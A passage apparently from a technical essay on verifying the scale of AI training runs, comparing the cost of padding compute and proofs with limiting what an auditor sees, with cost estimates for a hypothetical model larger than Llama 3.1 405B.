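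Limiting what the auditor sees is much cheaper than padding. The devices on the network can publish commitments instead of traffic volumes, and a trusted third party could read the power meters and report only whether the total matches the declared work within some margin. This saves tens of millions of dollars, but keeping the run's scale secret then depends on people and devices rather than on the proof.

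The cost gap between the two kinds of padding grows with the size of the run. Suppose a developer trains a model with twice the width of Llama 3.1 405B, and therefore four times the weights, on four times as much text. Training takes 16 times as many operations and costs about $1.6 billion at the same prices. The same number of sampled proofs would cost about $650,000, or 0.04 per cent of the budget, because their cost grows with the width and not with the amount of text. Padding to classes 2 times apart would add an average of about $290,000 for the proofs, compared with about $700 million for the run itself.
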